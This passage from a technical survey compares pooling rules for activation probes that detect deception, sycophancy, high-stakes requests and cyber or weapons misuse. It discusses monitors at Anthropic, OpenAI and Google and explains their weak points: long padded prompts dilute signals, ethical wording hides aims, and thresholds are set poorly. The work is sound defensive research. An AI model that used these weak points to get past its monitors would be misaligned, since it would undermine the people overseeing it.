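
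On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe trained on token labels had an AUROC of 0.87. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several generated answers differ, had 0.71. Token labels therefore work at this scale, but we can't tell from these figures how much they add, because Obeso and colleagues did not compare the probe with one fitted on averaged replies.

Labels of this kind are harder to obtain for deception. In Bajwa and Poesio's matched pairs, the replies are identical but their token scores differ, so the probe must be detecting something that no reader could mark in the reply. A web search can show that a date is wrong, but not that the model knew it was wrong. Some words can also be recognised as false only from the words that follow. In "The human heart has two chambers", "two" is wrong only because "chambers" follows, and in a causal model the hidden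 state at "two" cannot depend on that later word.

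## High-stakes requests, sycophancy and learned attention pooling

The deception experiments used different models, data and probes, so we can't tell from them whether the best choice of tokens depends on the behaviour. In a more controlled comparison, Bajwa and Poesio fitted the same five types of probe for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two use the difference of means, one on the last token and one on the mean over tokens. The other three use logistic regression, one on the last token, one on the mean, and one with attention pooling, which learns how to weight the tokens.

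### Five probes for three behaviours

Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.885 on held-out examples from the training data. The harder test used data that differed from the training data. The deception probes were trained on unfinished factual statements and tested on 796 examples from scenarios that pair honest replies with deceptive ones. The high-stakes probes were trained on single messages written by GPT-4o and tested on 2,984 real conversations between people and a chatbot. The sycophancy probes were trained on replies to professors who state a belief about subjects such as a city or a translation, and tested on the same kind of exchange about arithmetic.

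| AUROC on new data | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

With either estimator, mean pooling did better than the last token for high-stakes requests and worse for sycophancy. For deception, mean pooling greatly improved logistic regression but had little effect on difference of means. The 95 per cent intervals are about ±0.02 to ±0.04, so a gap like the one between 0.696 and 0.679 could be due to chance.

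Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for each behaviour using a mean-pooled difference of means. This slightly favours mean pooling, so the last token's lead on sycophancy is more convincing.

### Spread and concentrated evidence

In one high-stakes training example, a user asks for help with a dam that might fail, says that lives are at stake, and wants expert guidance immediately. These signs of high stakes are spread across the request, so averaging over its tokens includes all of them.

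The last token also has a problem specific to this test. It ends a user's message in training, but it may belong to the assistant in the test conversations, where Bajwa and Poesio allowed words from every speaker because any turn can raise the stakes. In both conversations they print, it ends a question from the assistant. The mean is less sensitive to this change because it still includes the user's words.

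In one sycophancy example from this dataset, a professor states that Bishkek is in Germany and asks where the assistant believes it is. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the candid reply has "Kyrgyzstan" instead. The two replies have identical text and hidden states before the country, so they differ only in the hidden states at the country and the full stop. The full stop is the last token, and its hidden state can include information from both the answer and the professor's claim.

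Bajwa and Poesio attribute mean pooling's weaker results to dilution by the shared words. In a matched pair like this one, those words cancel in the difference of means, but they still add noise when the probe scores new replies because their hidden states vary with the city and the conversation.

The data also contain candid replies that agree with a professor who is right, which make up 29 per cent of the candid training examples and do not cancel as neatly. The professor is wrong in every sycophantic example, so the opening words of the reply may carry information about whether the claim is false. A mean-pooled direction can pick up this information, although a false claim alone does not make the reply sycophantic.

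Those agreements should also stop a probe from succeeding just by noticing that a reply repeats the user's claim, but they do so only partly. Suppose a probe detects repetition and nothing else. It ranks every sycophantic reply above the 71 per cent of candid replies that correct the user, and it ties with the other 29 per cent. Its AUROC is

$$0.71 + \tfrac12 \times 0.29 = 0.855$$

The two last-token probes scored 0.976 and 0.975 on held-out facts of the same kind as the training facts, well above this. On arithmetic, the best probe scored 0.879, and both mean-pooled probes scored below 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar share of genuine agreements, much of the table's ranking could reflect how well each readout detects repetition. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

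The best probe, the difference of means at the last token, seems to detect more than repetition. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 20 per cent of the sycophantic replies, whereas a probe that detected only repetition would catch about 3 per cent. The other four probes caught between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent. However, the test has only 500 candid replies, so the threshold depends on the five that score highest.

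For deception, the choice of estimator matters as much as the choice of tokens. The last-token probes are trained on a word in the middle of an unfinished sentence, such as "as" in the earlier Pluto example, and then applied to the end of a finished reply. At the last token, logistic regression scored higher than the difference of means on held-out statements (0.996 against 0.948) but much lower on the new replies (0.571 against 0.696). It had probably fitted details specific to those unfinished sentences.

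The deception result also combines two different test sets. AI Liar has 27 pairs in which the assistant gives exactly the same answer under two descriptions of the situation, one of which makes the answer a lie. These pairs resemble the training data, and every probe except logistic regression at the last token scored above 0.95. Roleplaying has 371 pairs in which the honest and deceptive replies use different words, and no probe scored above 0.706. Each probe scored 0.26 to 0.34 lower on Roleplaying than on AI Liar, while the best and worst probes on Roleplaying differed by only 0.15.

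The best pooling rule therefore seems to depend on where the evidence appears in a text. Averaging suits evidence spread throughout the text, while reading a single position works when the evidence is concentrated there. Its location can depend more on how researchers build the dataset than on the behaviour itself. Sycophancy, for example, need not appear in the last word. In a demonstration by Bajwa and Poesio, a user asks whether to quit a job without worrying about money, and the reply starts with "Yes, of course!!" The highest token scores were on those opening words, far from the last token.

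This explanation came after the results, so it needs its own test. One could rewrite the sycophantic and candid replies so that the answer comes first and several neutral sentences follow. The last token should then lose much of its lead, unless the model carries the relevant information forward to the end.

### Six rules for high-stakes requests

Averaging also did well for high-stakes requests in an earlier and larger comparison, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested six rules on Llama-3.3-70B: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, and two weighted averages called softmax and attention pooling. They trained the probes on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations with chatbots.

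Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them, while using the last token consistently did badly. McKenzie and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Bajwa and Poesio's, that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation and only those three rules use every token. The order among the three is less certain, because attention had the highest average on the development data but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data.

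On one dataset of doctor-patient conversations, the maximum and the highest 40-token average nearly caught up. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes there depend on specific words. If so, only the location of the evidence changed, not the concept. However, this test set has only 86 examples.

The training data may also encourage averaging, which works well when many words each provide weak evidence. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9 per cent accuracy on this data, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high-stakes messages and "minor" and "whiskers" for low-stakes ones. The probes learned more than word counts, since the attention probe did much better than a word-based classifier on the test datasets. But single words could still mislead the attention probe. It flagged a message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery, and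 stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The token mask may also have made attention look better in this comparison than it would over the user's words alone. McKenzie and colleagues kept the chat template's tokens, which make up 53 per cent of a training example in the version that Bajwa and Poesio used. If those tokens carry no information about the stakes, they roughly halve the difference between the mean-pooled classes. They also make the mean depend on the length of the text. In the pair about a dam and a park, both requests come with 31 template tokens, which are 56 per cent of the longer text and 62 per cent of the shorter one. An attention probe can learn to ignore these tokens, which the mean has to include.

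On the real chatbot conversations that both studies used, the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues scored about 0.96, and that of Bajwa and Poesio scored 0.755. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that their smaller model is the reason, but model size is unlikely to explain most of the gap. When McKenzie and colleagues repeated their method on other models, the average AUROC over six datasets fell only from 0.916 to 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.913 with Gemma-3-27B. Bajwa and Poesio also used at most 3,000 training examples and a different mask and layer.

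Even the larger model's probe would be hard to use alone. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught about 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with about 55 per cent for the best language model they prompted or trained to classify the text. They recommend using probes as a low-compute first filter that flags possible high-stakes cases for a larger model or a specialised system to examine.

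### How attention pooling works

Attention pooling uses two learned vectors. The query $q$ decides how much weight each token gets, and the scoring vector $v$ decides what the token contributes:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q^\top h_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{q^\top h_k}}, \qquad s = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\, v^\top h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. Softmax pooling is the special case $q = v/\phi$, in which a token's own score determines its weight. The result is close to the mean when the constant $\phi$ is high and close to the maximum when it is low.

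Suppose one token in a text of 100 scores 5 and all the others score 0. The mean is 0.05. If the query gives that token a value of 4 and the others 0, its weight is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 99} \approx 0.36$$

and the text scores 1.8. In a text of 10,000 tokens the same token would get a weight of only 0.005, so attention pooling can still lose a short signal in a very long prompt.

A separate query allows the probe to locate a relevant token with one vector and score its content with another. For sycophancy, the query can locate the answer, and the scoring vector can then score whether the answer wrongly agrees with the user. In one example from Bajwa and Poesio, the answer token received 38 per cent of the weight.

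The query can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In one request from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" has a high score, but the query gives more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the request as low-stakes. They also found that ethical language could hide an unethical aim, as in prompts that advocate "responsible money laundering".

The scoring vector can also serve as a steering vector. Bajwa and Poesio steered with three directions: the mean-pooled difference of means, mean-pooled logistic regression, and the scoring vector of the attention probe. They asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour and measured how far steering moved its answer. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means steering closed the whole gap between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it.

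For deception and high-stakes requests, steering with the difference of means had the largest effect, although logistic regression was the better detector. On the real chatbot conversations, the effect at the highest strength was 1.34 for the difference of means, 0.68 for attention and 0.32 for logistic regression. For sycophancy, attention did best. On arithmetic, it reached 0.77 at the highest strength, while the difference of means fell to −0.92 at half that strength before rising to 0.40. Steering mostly changed the model's written text very little.

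This reversal for sycophancy may be due to pooling. The best sycophancy detector was the difference of means at the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. They left out both last-token directions because steering changes every token, while these directions come from only one. McKenzie and colleagues had also found last-token pooling weak. Of the three directions they did steer with, only the one from attention pooling could concentrate on the answer. Steering with the last-token difference of means would show whether the estimator or the pooling caused the reversal.

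### The mixed record of attention pooling

In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, attention pooling ranked second of five probes on new data for high-stakes requests and sycophancy, and third for deception. It is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where in the text the evidence is. Logistic regression on the mean did about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.774 over the three behaviours, compared with 0.767 for attention. The ranking can depend on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, attention caught 7.3 per cent of the high-stakes conversations and logistic regression on the mean caught 5.1 per cent.

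EleutherAI tested attention pooling on many classification tasks with two small Gemma models. The mean was usually more accurate than the last token on one collection of datasets and usually less accurate on another. An attention probe with one query had mixed results against the mean on the first collection and beat it on the second. A probe with eight queries mostly beat the mean, but it was not clearly better than the last token where the last token worked well. A position term allowed the probe to put almost all its weight on the last token, but training may not find a good weighting even when the probe can represent it.

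The choice of optimiser may explain part of attention's advantage in some comparisons. EleutherAI found that mean-pooled probes were more accurate when trained with L-BFGS than with AdamW. The eight-query probe always outperformed mean probes trained with AdamW, and usually outperformed those trained with L-BFGS. McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes with AdamW. Bajwa and Poesio trained their mean probes with L-BFGS, and these had a higher AUROC than attention probes for both deception and high-stakes requests. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the optimiser is only a possible explanation.

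The largest gains come from *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), which trained probes to detect toxic prompts. It reports F1, a score that combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic. On Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling scored 73.5, a simple learned weighting 80.5, and a more elaborate attention network 84.5. The order was the same on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and for Llama probes trained on a different safety dataset, which scored 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9.

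These gains can't all be due to the choice of tokens, because each probe also combines the model's layers, using the same method it uses for tokens. The simple weighting learns which layers to use, which fixed pooling cannot do. The simple weighting is also limited in how far it can concentrate on a few tokens. Its softmax inputs lie between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a text of 100 tokens, a single token can get at most 7 per cent of the weight. The improvement of 7 points on Llama therefore can't come from picking out one decisive word in a long prompt. The elaborate network has no such limit, but it has 35 million learned parameters, compared with about 100,000 for the simple weighting and 3,000 for fixed pooling.

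Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found that attention pooling did worse than averaging over the tokens of a reply, even after they balanced the classes. They wanted to reuse a probe on a model it was not trained on, so they described each text by the angles between its hidden states and those of a fixed set of reference texts, which gives every model the same number of coordinates. For safety monitoring, the probe predicts whether Llama Guard 3 will label a reply as unsafe. The main experiments use the average over tokens.

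### Why learned weights need positive examples

Bakker and Louizos trained their safety probes on 600 prompts per dataset. In a further test on three other models, only 1.0 to 4.8 per cent of the replies to one set of prompts were unsafe. At those rates, 600 prompts would yield 6 to 29 unsafe replies. A linear probe on the mean has to learn one vector from those replies, while an attention probe also has to learn which tokens matter without token labels.

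The way the query learns makes this harder. A small change in $q$ changes the text's score by

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial q} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j\,(v^\top h_j - s)\,h_j$$

Training raises the score of an unsafe reply by moving the query towards tokens that already score above the reply's current average and away from those that score below it. This works well if $v$ already represents something close to the right property. But if $v$ reflects an accidental pattern in the training data, the query gives more weight to the tokens where that pattern is strongest, and those tokens then influence $v$ more.

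Suppose only six replies are unsafe and four of them happen to mention a dose in milligrams. An attention probe can put most of its weight on the doses and fit those four replies almost perfectly. Mean pooling can pick up the same coincidence, but averaging in the other words of each reply limits its effect. With several hundred unsafe replies on varied subjects, no such detail would help identify most of them.

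Class balancing does not solve this problem. With 6 unsafe replies and 594 safe ones, giving each unsafe reply 99 times the weight makes the two classes count equally in training. This stops the probe from treating every reply as safe, but the probe still has only 6 unsafe replies from which to learn what unsafe replies have in common.

McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling worked best on small training sets, and that attention and softmax pooling needed about 100 examples to overtake it. Softmax pooling learns no more parameters than the mean does, so its disadvantage on small datasets suggests that the feedback between scores and weights causes part of the problem, in addition to the extra parameters of an attention probe. The figure of 100 comes from a balanced and fairly clean dataset, so a probe for a rare behaviour in messy data may need many more.

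### Covariance pooling

Every rule so far reduces a text to one vector or one weighted average of token scores. Covariance pooling instead records which features of the hidden states tend to occur together. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested it on models that predict real-world events. Their probes estimate whether a forecast will prove correct. The rule is

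$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (L^\top h_j)(R^\top h_j)^\top$$

The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ each reduce a hidden state to $k$ numbers, with $k = 64$ in the main experiments. At each token, the probe multiplies every number from $L$ by every number from $R$, then averages each product over the text. A final layer weights each of the $k^2$ averages.

If $W$ contains those weights, the score, apart from a constant, is

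$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^\top (L W R^\top)\, h_j$$

Covariance pooling is therefore still an average over token scores, but each score is quadratic in the hidden state instead of linear. This lets it distinguish texts that have the same mean. For example, a text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a text with (0, 1) and (0, −1) both have a mean of zero, but the average square of the first coordinate is 1 in the first text and 0 in the second. Hara and colleagues' collapse score measures how often ordinary averaging hides differences of this kind. The quadratic scores also give large values more influence, but averaging still dilutes a moderate signal in a few tokens of a long text.

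The main test used an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model derived from Qwen3-8B. Sarfati and colleagues found that attention probes were good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes ranked forecasts equally well and gave more accurate probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of forecasts that were correct. It was 0.044 for the covariance probe they selected and 0.093 for the probabilities written in the model's answers. Both ranked the forecasts equally well, so AUROC, which measures only ranking, would not have shown this difference.

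Sarfati and colleagues did not choose covariance pooling for every model. On GLM-4.7-Flash it had the highest AUROC, 0.790, but they preferred a probe on the mean, with an AUROC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.054. On GLM-4.5-Air they chose an attention probe, with an AUROC of 0.783 and a calibration error of 0.102. They trained these probes on 11,835 examples, far more than most safety datasets contain for a rare behaviour.

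For maths problems, the last token worked best on the validation data. The probe read the hidden state immediately before the model wrote its final answer. On competition problems, it separated correct from incorrect solutions by Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best measure based on the model's token probabilities. That position comes after all the reasoning, so the model can gather the evidence there, as it can at the full stop of a one-line sycophantic reply.

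## Misuse probes on very long prompts

Most texts in the experiments so far had a few thousand tokens at most, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few hundred. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes detect requests for help with a cyberattack in long prompts. The scoring rule determined whether a linear probe caught almost all of these requests or almost none.

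### Short training prompts, long test prompts

The probes read a prompt's hidden states at a layer halfway through the model. Misuse is hard to detect because people doing legitimate security work, such as trying to understand a past data breach or checking code for vulnerabilities, use much the same words as attackers.

The training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long, whereas the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by padding short requests with code from public repositories on related subjects. In the attacks, they placed the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 200-token request would make up about 0.02 per cent of such a prompt.

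This test favours scoring rules that respond to short passages, because the evidence is in one place. The harmless long prompts are also fairly easy to classify, since they contain ordinary coding requests rather than long discussions of security.

### One direction, opposite verdicts

Two of the linear probes learn their direction in the same way, from the mean over all tokens. One also uses the mean for scoring. The other computes a score $s_j$ for each token, keeps a moving average and reports its highest value:

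$$e_0 = 0, \qquad e_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\,e_{j-1}, \qquad s = \max_j e_j$$

Kramár and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the latest token gets half the weight and the latest three get 87.5%. If one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, the result is 2.5, whether the prompt has a hundred tokens or a million.

The mean probe missed 99.13 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 0.5 per cent of the long ordinary prompts. The moving-average probe missed 1.73 per cent of the attacks and flagged 13.55 per cent of the ordinary prompts. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 attacks and 812 ordinary prompts, in which the mean probe caught 2 attacks and the moving-average probe caught 227. On those counts, the two probes classified at least 225 attacks differently. Their directions may differ slightly, because Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting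 points and kept the best run for each scoring rule. Each probe also had its own threshold.

The moving average was much too sensitive in another test. It flagged 46 of 61 harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity (75.41 per cent), while the mean flagged 8.20 per cent. These conversations imitate attacks that reveal their purpose over several turns, but they never become malicious. One alarming phrase can push the moving average over the threshold, whatever the rest of the conversation contains.

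### Hard maxima and rolling windows

The same reversal occurs with attention pooling. Kramár and colleagues first pass each hidden state through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$, and then use several attention heads, each with its own query and scoring vector. Averaging with attention weights can still dilute a short signal, so the hard-maximum rule drops the weights and adds up the highest value that each of the $H$ heads finds anywhere in the prompt:

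$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_i^\top y_j$$

The rolling-window rule keeps the attention weights but applies them within short windows. For one head, with a window of $w$ tokens ending at position $t$, it is

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{q^\top y_j}, \qquad s = \max_t \bar v_t$$

With $w = 10$, each token competes only with its neighbours. The last column of the table gives the weighted error that Kramár and colleagues use to rank their methods. This error combines these results with those on six other test sets.

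| Fitted with | Scored with | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Mean | Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Hard maxima | 0.0% | 43.97% | 70.49% | 21.93% |
| Hard maxima | Hard maxima | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 5.35% |
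| Rolling window | Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Rolling window | Hard maxima | 1.73% | 1.85% | 11.48% | 2.50% |
| Attention, including long prompts | Attention | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 2.38% |

Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged no ordinary long prompts and missed most attacks. This contradicts one passage where they write that attention probes flag too much on long prompts.

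Replacing attention with hard maxima at scoring time removed the misses but made the probe flag 44 per cent of ordinary long prompts. A probe that also used hard maxima in training flagged only 7.76 per cent. One likely reason is that a single high-scoring token in a harmless training prompt hardly changes an average, so training does little to suppress it. With a maximum, that token can determine the score, so training can suppress it. Training with hard maxima does not reliably prevent false alarms, however, since a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14 per cent.

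Kramár and colleagues selected the probe that uses the rolling window for both fitting and scoring. Scoring it with hard maxima gave a slightly lower error, but the results varied much more between training runs. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also produced a design that takes maxima over tokens, although it started from an attention probe. The search used feedback from some long prompts, so it doesn't show that data from short prompts alone would lead to the same design.

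Training on long prompts also solved the problem. An ordinary attention probe trained this way had the lowest error of any probe in the table, but training took 22 times the computing resources because the hidden states of such long prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Attention pooling can therefore work at this length if the probe is trained on long examples.

The advantage of windows and maxima seems to depend on the change in length. When Kramár and colleagues compared their designs with Gemma-2-9B on public classification datasets without such a change, attention did about as well as any of them. This fits the high-stakes results of McKenzie and colleagues, in which averaging did better than rolling windows.

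### The weighted error and the threshold

The ranking of the probes depends on how much a missed attack counts compared with a false alarm. The published errors match the formula

$$E = \frac{5m + 2f_{\text{security}} + 50f_{\text{ordinary}}}{57}$$

Here $m$ is the average miss rate over five sets of attacks, $f_{\text{security}}$ is the average false positive rate on two sets of harmless security prompts, and $f_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false positive rate on short and long ordinary prompts.

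Missing every long attack adds only 1.8 percentage points to the weighted error $E$, the same as flagging 4 per cent of long ordinary prompts. A monitor can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss most long attacks. The attention probe missed 88 per cent of them, yet its error was lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to do the same task.

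Even the ranking of the two linear probes depends on how errors are averaged across test sets. Read literally, the paper's formula gives each test set its own weight instead of averaging within the three groups first. This would reverse the ranking, with an error of 12.3 per cent for the mean probe and 8.5 per cent for the moving-average probe.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise the weighted error on validation data containing only short prompts. Such a threshold can be too low for long prompts when the probe's score is a maximum taken across the prompt. The moving-average probe flagged 1.01 per cent of short ordinary prompts and 13.55 per cent of long ones.

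An earlier version of the analysis used a weight of 1 instead of 5 for missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The results on long prompts changed a great deal for some probes:

| Probe | Missed, weight 5 | Flagged, weight 5 | Missed, weight 1 | Flagged, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
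| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| Attention, scored by hard maxima | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.16% | 3.82% |
| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |

With hard maxima, the false positive rate fell from 44 to 4 per cent, while the probe still caught almost 98 per cent of the attacks. The threshold therefore probably caused much of the poor result in the main comparison, although the weights also affect which of the 100 training runs gets selected. The moving average improved less in conversations and still flagged 67.21 per cent of the harmless ones.

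The choice of training run also affects which probe ranks ahead. The selected run of the moving-average probe had a test error of 8.6 per cent, but the best of its 100 runs had 4.7 per cent. For the mean probe, the selected run had 6.2 per cent and the best had 6.1 per cent, so the moving average would have ranked ahead if its best run had been selected.

The differences among the leading probes are too small to rank them. When Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled the training runs, the selected rolling-window probe beat the best design from the automated search 51 per cent of the time and its own hard-maximum variant 48 per cent. It beat both linear probes in every resample. This supports using the rolling-window probe instead of either linear probe, but not any particular choice among the top designs. The resampling captures variation between training runs but not the uncertainty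 from small test sets, such as the set of 61 harmless conversations.

### Scoring rules at Anthropic

The moving-average rule comes from earlier work at Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Probes using the mean did worse than the smallest language model they trained for the task, which costs 0.6 per cent as much to run as the model it protects. With the moving average, the same kind of probe performed between classifiers that cost 2 and 9 per cent as much to run as the protected model. They think the mean did worse because of dilution.

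Cunningham and colleagues use a different moving average from the one tested on Gemini. They convert each token's score into a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ a single token can add at most 0.5 to the result. The formula Kramár and colleagues give averages raw scores, so it does not limit how much one extreme token can add. Two monitors with the same name, direction and $\alpha$ can therefore rank prompts differently.

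A later Anthropic system also changes how the probe learns. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the token scores $z_t$ over 16 tokens during training and give the highest averages the most weight in the loss:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad \mathcal L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

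The label $y$ applies to a whole exchange between user and assistant, but the weighted loss gives little weight to any harmless tokens at the start of a harmful exchange. In a harmless exchange, it gives the most weight to the highest-scoring passage, which is the most likely to cause a false alarm.

When the monitor runs, it replaces the 16-token mean with a moving average, because that requires storing only one number between tokens. The monitor responds as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so in effect it uses the maximum score over the exchange. In tests on recorded attacks, combining smoothing with weighting let fewer attacks through than either method alone. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. These tests cut texts off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show whether a 16-token window also works well on texts of a million tokens.

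Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe flagged about 5.5 per cent of traffic and passed it to a language-model classifier. Based on both scores combined, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, or roughly one in 110 of those flagged. A sensitive scoring rule is easier to accept when a second classifier can correct its false alarms. Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit when they sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8 per cent of prompts on which their selected probe was least certain. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

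### Averaging the highest windows

Rules close to a maximum can mistake a technical term for a harmful request. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for chemical and biological weapons often flagged harmless expert discussions for this reason, even with many such discussions in the training data. They proposed training on the average of the $K$ highest window scores instead of concentrating on the very highest:

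$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar z_t$$

Here $T_K$ contains the positions of the $K = 8$ highest 16-token averages. The aim is to require several pieces of evidence, but the windows overlap, so a single token appears in 16 of them. If that token scores 16 and all the others score 0, the eight highest windows all score 1, and their average is the same as the maximum. The formula alone therefore can't prevent a single word from triggering the probe. He et al. address the problem more directly by adding a penalty for uneven scores within harmless texts.

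He and colleagues scored probes on texts about chemical weapons using a form of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rolling-window attention probe scored 70.1 per cent, Anthropic's method scored 78.9, and averaging the highest-scoring windows gave 81.0. Adding the penalty raised this to 81.7. The order was the same on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but on Llama the gains from 78.9 to 81.0 and from 81.0 to 81.7 are small compared with the variation between training runs. The texts about chemical and biological weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. He and colleagues report that long technical conversations still cause false alarms.

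### Setting thresholds on whole sessions

A coding agent's session can grow as long as the prompts in the Gemini tests, and one alert is enough to interrupt it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for this setting on Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary at each token, so it can use earlier context without averaging over it. A session counts as flagged if the probe's score crosses the threshold at any token.

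Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds on whole sessions, allowing alerts in at most 5 per cent of harmless validation sessions. Half of the validation sessions had more than 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000, so the thresholds already accounted for the many chances of a false alarm in a long session. Among 3,217 other harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56 per cent and an attention probe flagged 1.62 per cent.

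These figures are much lower than the 13.55 per cent for the moving average on Gemini, but the model, training data and harmless texts all differ, so the threshold may explain only part of the gap. The coding sessions contained no attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the probe would miss at that length. In synthetic sessions with attacks, detection became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer. Only 29 of those sessions had a passage to score after 128,000 tokens or more.

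The labels also affect what the probe learns. Alfano and colleagues split each session into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled every passage. The resulting probe was better at locating harmful passages than one trained with a single label per session, but worse at detecting whether a session contained any. A developer who wants to stop a particular action may therefore need different training labels from one who wants to select whole sessions for review.

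OpenAI's probe uses attention pooling with a decay that reduces the influence of older tokens, according to a comparison of published designs by Alfano and colleagues. The online post *Rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI's activation classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass concerning cases on for closer investigation. The Google, Anthropic and OpenAI designs in the comparison all use windows, moving averages or decay to limit how far distant text can dilute a recent signal.

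## Steering vectors and the difference between reading and changing

Researchers often use a direction that detects a concept well as a steering vector too. But a high AUROC doesn't show that steering along it will change the model's behaviour, because a probe only reads hidden states, whereas the effect of steering depends on what the rest of the model does with the changed ones.

### One family of directions, two tests

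Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment on three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used the covariance-corrected directions introduced earlier, $w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, scaled to length 1. As $\lambda$ increases, the correction for the spread within each class weakens and the direction approaches the difference of means. The $\lambda$ values below are multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, to make them comparable between models.

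A strong push changes many things besides the concept, so a direction could look like a good steering vector only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_a(v \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_a$ are the probabilities of the next token $v$ without steering and with steering at strength $a$. The comparison uses the same $K$ for all directions. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

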